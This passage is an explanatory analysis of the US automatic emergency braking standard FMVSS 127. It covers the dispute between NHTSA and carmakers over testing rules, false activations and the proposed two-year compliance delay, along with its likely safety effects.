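The standard also bans a button whose only purpose is to turn the system off, except in police vehicles. The system may switch off in certain modes, such as towing or low-range four-wheel drive. Outside those modes, it must be on again each time the driver starts the car.

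Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow an off switch for unusual situations, such as driving on a racetrack, in a parade or in support of riders at a bicycle race. Volkswagen submitted data on more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where off switches are legal. Drivers had turned AEB off on fewer than 1 in 20,000 trips. NHTSA replied that American roads and drivers are different, but it cited no American figures. The ban on off switches makes it more important to prevent false activations, because an owner whose car often brakes for no reason would have no simple way to turn AEB off.

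### UN Regulation 152 and requirements in other countries

The main international standard, UN Regulation 152, is easier to meet. It includes pedestrian tests at up to 60 km/h (37 mph), but the car must avoid the dummy completely only at the lower speeds. In the faster tests, it can hit the dummy if it has slowed enough first. A car could therefore be legal in Europe but fail Standard 127.

The European Union's requirement came sooner, applying to new types of car from July 2024 and to all new cars from July 2026. Japan began requiring pedestrian AEB on new domestic models in November 2021, and Australia extended its requirement to all new light vehicles in August 2026.

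### From the 2024 rule to the 2026 proposal

*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a law firm's account, traces the dispute up to April 2026. The main carmaker group involved is the Alliance for Automotive Innovation.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Congress orders a rule requiring automatic braking on new passenger vehicles |
| June 2023 | NHTSA proposes Standard 127 |
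| May 2024 | NHTSA issues the standard, with a 2029 deadline |
| June 2024 | The Alliance and several carmakers petition NHTSA to reconsider |
| November 2024 | NHTSA makes small changes but rejects the main requests |
| January 17, 2025 | The Alliance asks a federal appeals court to review the standard |
| January 20, 2025 | The new Trump administration tells agencies to consider postponing rules not yet in effect |
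| February 2025 | The court pauses the case at the Transportation Department's request, which the Alliance does not oppose |
| March 2026 | The department tells the court it is preparing a two-year extension |
| November 24, 2026 | NHTSA announces the proposal |

One of the small changes in 2024 was to the test in which a child dummy walks out from behind parked cars. The Alliance calculated that a narrow car might have only 0.15 seconds to detect the dummy and start braking if every allowed measurement error reduced the time available. NHTSA confirmed the problem. The gap between the test car and the parked cars was meant to be 1 meter but could be as small as 0.75 meters, and the dummy crosses that 25 cm difference in about 0.18 seconds. NHTSA changed the test setup to keep the gap at 1 meter or more.

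The court has not ruled on whether the standard is lawful. By law, a federal vehicle standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. NHTSA argues that it can require technology that carmakers have not yet developed, so the standard can be practicable even if no current car meets all of it.

The new proposal would also move the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. It would clarify the allowed variation in test speeds and add a procedure for checking that a car can detect its own malfunctions. The Alliance asked for such a procedure in 2024, but NHTSA refused to put one in the standard.

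The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. NHTSA is asking for data on whether the standard is practicable and on the risks of false activation. Those questions concern more than the deadline, so the agency may also be considering changes to the tests.

### Can cars meet the standard by 2029?

The carmakers' best evidence is NHTSA's own research. According to the Alliance, the cars NHTSA tested hit the pedestrian dummy in more than a quarter of runs at just 10 mph. No car avoided the dummy every time in the dark at 40 mph, the top speed in Standard 127's pedestrian tests. NHTSA now says its preliminary tests of 2025 models show that the systems still have trouble at high speed and in low light.

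In 2024, NHTSA drew a more hopeful conclusion from its research. One car tested in 2023 avoided contact in every pedestrian test and in all but three of the tests with vehicles. In those three, it hit the target at about 3 mph or less. The car cost less than the average new car, and its maker had not designed it to meet the standard. This result is hard to reconcile with the Alliance's claim about 40 mph in the dark, though NHTSA and the Alliance may be describing different sets of tests. Elsewhere in the same document, NHTSA says only that a car avoided contact in "most runs."

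NHTSA also pointed to rapid progress. In IIHS tests at 43 mph, the share of models that avoided hitting a stopped vehicle in every run rose from 10% in model year 2023 to 56% in 2024. Those tests do not directly measure how well the systems avoid pedestrians, but AAA's night tests show large improvements there too.

So the agency needs more than the unquantified results it has released for 2025 models to support its claim that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected." If most of those models barely touched the dummy, three more years might be enough. If many never braked, the case would be stronger both for a delay and for requiring better systems.

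NHTSA originally proposed to apply most of the requirements after three years and all of them after four. The final rule already gave most carmakers more than five years, and the proposed delay would give them more than seven.

The Alliance also says that the standard will make cars more expensive. NHTSA estimated the benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs. Carmakers dispute its cost estimates, but the costs would have to be at least 17 times what NHTSA estimated to cancel out the estimated benefits. The best car in the 2023 tests was moderately priced, which suggests that good performance doesn't require very expensive equipment, although one model is limited evidence.

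### The no-contact rule and repeat runs

Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow impacts at up to 10 km/h (6 mph). The agency refused, arguing that hitting a person is unacceptable at any speed. It estimated what allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would cost each year:

| Outcome | Additional people per year |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | 2,192 |
| Moderate injury | 31 |
| Serious injury | 3 |
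| Death | 1 |

NHTSA values these losses at $179.1 million a year, or 4.9% of the benefit it expects from the pedestrian part of the standard. By that estimate, a standard that allowed gentle contact would keep about 95% of the benefit and nearly all of the reduction in deaths. This is the best argument for a compromise if the allowance would make it much easier for carmakers to meet the 2029 deadline, but they have not shown that it would.

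Carmakers also wanted a car to be able to pass after failing some runs, for example by avoiding the dummy in five runs out of seven. Under the current standard, one contact is a failure, and there is no limit on how many times NHTSA can test a car. The table shows how much this matters over seven runs, assuming the runs are independent:

| How often the car avoids the dummy | Chance of avoiding it in all seven runs | Chance of avoiding it in at least five |
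|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 93% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 70% | 99.6% |
| 75% | 13% | 76% |

A car that avoids the pedestrian 95% of the time would often fail a test that requires success in every run, but requiring only five successes in seven runs would usually let through a car that hits the pedestrian a quarter of the time.

The Alliance noted that an existing brake standard allows several attempts. NHTSA answered that those attempts make up for differences in how human test drivers press the pedal, while in the AEB tests the car or a robot applies the brakes. That is true, but a car's automatic braking can also vary from run to run, as the Malibu's did in AAA's night tests. This variation makes it harder for a carmaker to be sure of passing, but it also endangers pedestrians, which is a good reason for a safety standard to penalize it.

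### Would the standard cause more false activations?

To avoid contact at higher speeds, a car has to brake earlier, often while the pedestrian is still outside its path and may stop before entering it. Volkswagen made this argument in its petition, warning that unnecessary early braking would lead to rear-end collisions.

The Alliance added that in the test with the hidden child, the car may have only 0.35 seconds to respond, which is less time than a driver behind it would need to react. The risk of a rear-end crash is real, but it also exists when the car must brake to avoid hitting a child.

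NHTSA called the carmakers' concerns largely speculative because they had no data showing that false activations would increase. But NHTSA also had no data to support the assumption in its own analysis that the rate would stay the same as in current cars. It acknowledged that a higher rate would reduce the benefits, but argued that this was unlikely to change the overall result because the benefits were so much larger than the costs. By its figures, extra crashes caused by false activations would have to cancel out about 94% of the benefits before the standard did more harm than good.

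That seems unlikely. In the false-activation cases that NHTSA has investigated, few crashes were reported relative to the number of cars. But those cars did not have to meet Standard 127, and false activations could annoy drivers enough to turn them against the technology even if few of them crashed.

The two sides also disagree about who should be responsible for false activations. NHTSA plans to deal with them mainly through investigations and recalls. The Alliance considers this unfair, because a carmaker could have to recall cars for a side effect of meeting the standard. It compares false activations to the injuries some people suffered from early airbags, which had to inflate with so much force. NHTSA replies that the force was inherent in the old airbag standard, while false activations come from poor design.

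NHTSA's reply is convincing when a car brakes for a steel plate or a shadow, but weaker when the car brakes for someone walking quickly toward the curb, because even perfect sensors cannot always show whether that person will stop. A test in which the dummy stops at the edge of the car's path would help settle the dispute by measuring how often cars brake unnecessarily. It would also discourage carmakers from passing the other tests by making cars brake for everyone.

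### Objections to the delay

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and says it "further imperils the safety of all who use our roadways." The organization, an alliance of insurers and consumer, medical, public health and law enforcement groups, argues that carmakers have had years to prepare and that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. It also opposes any weakening of the tests.

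The 90% figure is evidence that carmakers can install the technology widely, but not that they can meet the standard, because it includes systems that only slow the car a little, which is all the industry's voluntary commitment requires.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety also says the Transportation Department is being inconsistent by speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking, while delaying AEB in ordinary cars. The comparison is partly fair, but self-driving cars can carry many more sensors, including several lidars, at a cost few private buyers would accept.

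A stronger argument for a binding deadline is that ratings and voluntary promises may not be enough. In its 2024 rule, NHTSA noted that only about 70% of vehicles had electronic stability control or adequate rear visibility when those features were in its ratings program but not yet required. It also doubted that buyers would choose cars for pedestrian AEB as readily as for features that protect the people inside. But more than 90% of new cars have pedestrian AEB without a legal requirement, so this concern now applies mainly to how well the systems work.

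IIHS has not publicly taken a side on the delay. It asked NHTSA for a pedestrian AEB rule in 2022, and it told the agency that some cars were already avoiding collisions in the proposed vehicle-to-vehicle tests. But when IIHS reported the new proposal on December 2, 2026, it neither supported nor criticized it. Its president, David Harkey, praised carmakers for going beyond their original commitment before the federal standard applies. He advised buyers to check that a car has AEB until the standard takes effect.

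### What a delay would change

A delay would mainly affect how well new cars brake for pedestrians, especially in the dark, rather than how many have the system. Carmakers could sell about two more model years of cars that fail Standard 127, and those cars would stay on the road for well over a decade. They would make up roughly a tenth of all registered vehicles.

NHTSA's estimate of 362 lives saved a year implies that a two-year delay could eventually lead to about 720 more deaths, probably including those of at least 280 pedestrians. These figures assume that no carmaker would meet the standard early, but many probably would, at least on some models, because they design cars years ahead and compete for ratings. Forecasts based on track tests have also tended to overstate the benefits of automatic braking on the road. A delay would therefore probably lead to fewer deaths than these figures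 imply, but still many more than the one pedestrian death a year that NHTSA expects from allowing low-speed contact.

The delay would not remove AEB from cars that have it, and NHTSA could still order recalls for dangerous false activations. IIHS would continue its night tests, and pedestrian AEB would still join US NCAP for model year 2027. Carmakers would still need to meet Europe's requirements for cars they sell there.

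But until the standard applies, no US law stops a carmaker from leaving pedestrian detection out of a new model or selling a system that does not work at night. The voluntary commitment does not either, since it has no pedestrian test. It also allows up to 5% of a carmaker's vehicles to have no AEB. IIHS points out that the commitment has no separate target for heavy pickups and vans, so those exceptions could be concentrated among the vehicles most dangerous to pedestrians.
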